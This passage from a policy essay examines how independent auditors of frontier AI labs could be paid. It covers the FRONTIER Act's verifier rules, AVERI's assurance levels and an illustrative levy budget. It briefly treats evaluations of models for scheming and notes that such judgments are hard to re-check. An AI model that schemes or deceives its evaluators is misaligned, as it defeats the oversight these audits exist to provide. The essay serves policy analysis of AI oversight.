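The federal bill is more ambitious. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and it was still with House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that an earlier draft would have had the American testing centre certify the verifiers. The July version gives that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

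The bill would require large labs to have a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. It would judge whether the lab's safeguards were good enough and whether the lab followed its own rules. The bill sets a rough standard for passing, which is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Applying that standard would depend almost entirely on the verifier's judgment, and the people who benefit from a model may not be the ones at risk.

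Several of the bill's terms would make it harder to soften a report:

- The verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and the lab at the same time, at least every six months.
- The Under Secretary could read the unredacted version, and could order a fresh assessment to see whether the findings hold up.
- A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and the lab had failed to act.

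The first two should raise *q*, the chance of exposure, and the third should raise *L*, what the verifier then loses. But the bill also reduces *L* by protecting licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to show wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is probably necessary, because no evaluator could pay for the damage from a catastrophe and few would risk being liable for it. The main deterrent would then have to be the threat of losing the licence.

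The bill would require a verifier to show that it is independent of the AI industry as a whole and to report its sources of funding. Read strictly, that could disqualify an organisation that depends on labs' fees, yet the bill requires labs to hire verifiers and provides no other way to pay them. Whoever wrote the licensing rules would have to decide how much lab money was too much. The bill also calls for a yearly report from Congress's auditors on whether there are enough verifiers and what threatens their independence, so its sponsors seem to expect problems.

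Supporters, including Fathom, welcomed the prospect of competition among independent verifiers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* traces the approach to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which governments set the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. On this view, verifiers would build track records, and bad ones would lose business.

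Competition among verifiers could reward skill and speed if buyers want those, but plants in Gujarat used it to find lenient auditors. A verifier's track record is also less informative when the failures that matter are rare. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening in any year, a verifier that never looks for the cause still has about a 90% chance of seeing no catastrophe in its first ten years (0.99¹⁰).

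### AVERI's four levels

An audit can be anything from a few days of document review to a permanent presence inside a lab, so AVERI's launch paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest involves time-limited checks of a system, and the highest involves continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. According to MINT Research, the paper has 48 authors and argues that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information.

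The levels are also a useful guide to funding. A limited check has a defined start and end, so a lab can order it and pay a fee. But if an auditor is supposed to catch a deceitful company, that company would use its power to dismiss the auditor. Payment by the lab therefore becomes harder to justify at the higher levels, unless someone else hires the auditor.

AVERI's funding rule is close to METR's. It refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts computing credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. Its founder, Miles Brundage, doesn't think everyone has to follow this rule. He has suggested pooled industry funding, or a system in which "auditees can pay but not select", much like the one Gujarat eventually adopted. He is most confident that an explicit policy would be better than drifting towards company money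 and weak standards.

### A levy with numbers

A levy would combine Brundage's two suggestions and make the payments compulsory. In a small precedent, Illinois will charge each large developer its share of the state's cost of running the new law, and Cooley notes that New York has a similar charge. That money pays for officials, but a state could collect money for evaluators in the same way.

Suppose, with invented figures, that five labs have a combined revenue of $100 billion a year and the law charges them 0.2% of it. The pool receives $200 million. A lab with half of the revenue pays $100 million and one with 2% pays $4 million. A board with no ties to labs or evaluators holds the money. It keeps a list of qualified evaluators for each kind of test, and when a lab is about to release a major model, it draws one by lot. The board might spend a year's income like this:

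| Purpose | How the board arrives at the sum | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing new models | 20 releases, at a fixed fee of $3 million each | $60 million |
| Re-checks | A second evaluator repeats 4 of the 20, chosen at random | $12 million |
| Teams inside the labs | 5 teams at $5 million each | $25 million |
| New shared tests | Writing longer tasks and timing people on them | $50 million |
| Open-ended research | Grants that don't promise a result | $25 million |
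| Reserve | For emergencies, or years when revenue falls | $20 million |
| Administration | 4% of the pool | $8 million |

Suppose an evaluator earns $6 million a year from the pool. The lab can complain about a harsh report but has no vote on the next draw, so perhaps the report adds only 2 percentage points to the evaluator's chance of losing that work, an expected cost of $120,000. If the evaluator softens the report, there is a 20% chance of a re-check and, say, a 50% chance that the re-check reveals the softening. Exposure would remove it from the list for two years and cost it $12 million. Softening the report therefore has an expected cost of $1.2 million (10% of $12 million), ten times the expected cost of honesty.

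This works well for a hacking test but much less well for a judgment about scheming, which is harder to re-check. If a re-check had only a 5% chance of revealing a softened judgment, the overall chance of exposure would be 1% and softening would also cost $120,000, so the evaluator would be no better off being honest. For this kind of work, the pool would have to rely more on the lottery, on publishing the evidence and on evaluators' scruples.

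New methods could make re-checks easier to arrange. In a pilot with Google in the summer of 2026, AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on questions that Google couldn't see, while the model's weights stayed hidden from AVERI. They used a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts data so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Protecting the data this way should add less than 5% to the computing needed, and most of the expense came from legal agreements and reviewing code. A levy board could negotiate those agreements once and reuse them. However, the pilot ran on a single chip, and AVERI had to trust Google for part of the verification. AVERI took no payment and gave its results to Google without publishing a score.

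Under a levy, the lottery might pick Apollo for every test of scheming because there are so few evaluators. For the lottery to offer a real choice, the board would first have to spend some of the research money on building up a second team, which might take years.

Evaluators that get most of their income from the board may also avoid embarrassing it, for instance by not saying that the tests it chose have stopped working. Governments and labs would both want a say in who sits on the board. It would help to give board members long fixed terms, publish a list of grants, and let evaluators keep some income from donors.

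A levy on revenue is convenient, but revenue is a poor measure of risk because a lab could train a dangerous model for internal use and sell almost nothing. A levy on AI development spending would cover that lab, and the FRONTIER Act already defines such spending to decide which labs are large. Spending may also be harder than AI revenue to hide among a big company's other business, though accountants would still dispute what counts.

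Most importantly, a levy provides money but not access. An evaluator with a $3 million fee and no right to see the model would still be in much the same position as METR was in 2023. The law would have to combine the pool with something like Illinois's right to materials, and extend that right to models, training records and staff.

Here is how the five main ways of paying compare, assuming that the levy has an independent board and that required audits follow the Illinois law.

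| | Independence | Access | Scale | Speed | Room for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | No fee to lose, but labs control access and donors may have interests | By invitation | Enough for METR, uncertain for lesser-known evaluators | Quick once the money is in hand | Wide |
| Direct fees | Weak if one lab provides most of the income | By invitation, though a client has some reason to help | Can grow with demand | Quick | Narrow, unless the contract pays for time |
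| Public institutes | No fee to lose, but exposed to ministers | Voluntary for now | Depends on the budget | Quick where an agreement exists | Fairly wide |
| Required audits | The lab chooses and pays, but can't do without | A legal right to relevant materials | Every lab above the threshold | First audits due from 2028 | Very little, since the auditor checks compliance |
| Levy | Strong, if labs can't influence the board | None without a separate legal right | $200 million a year in the example | Slow to set up | $75 million a year in the example |
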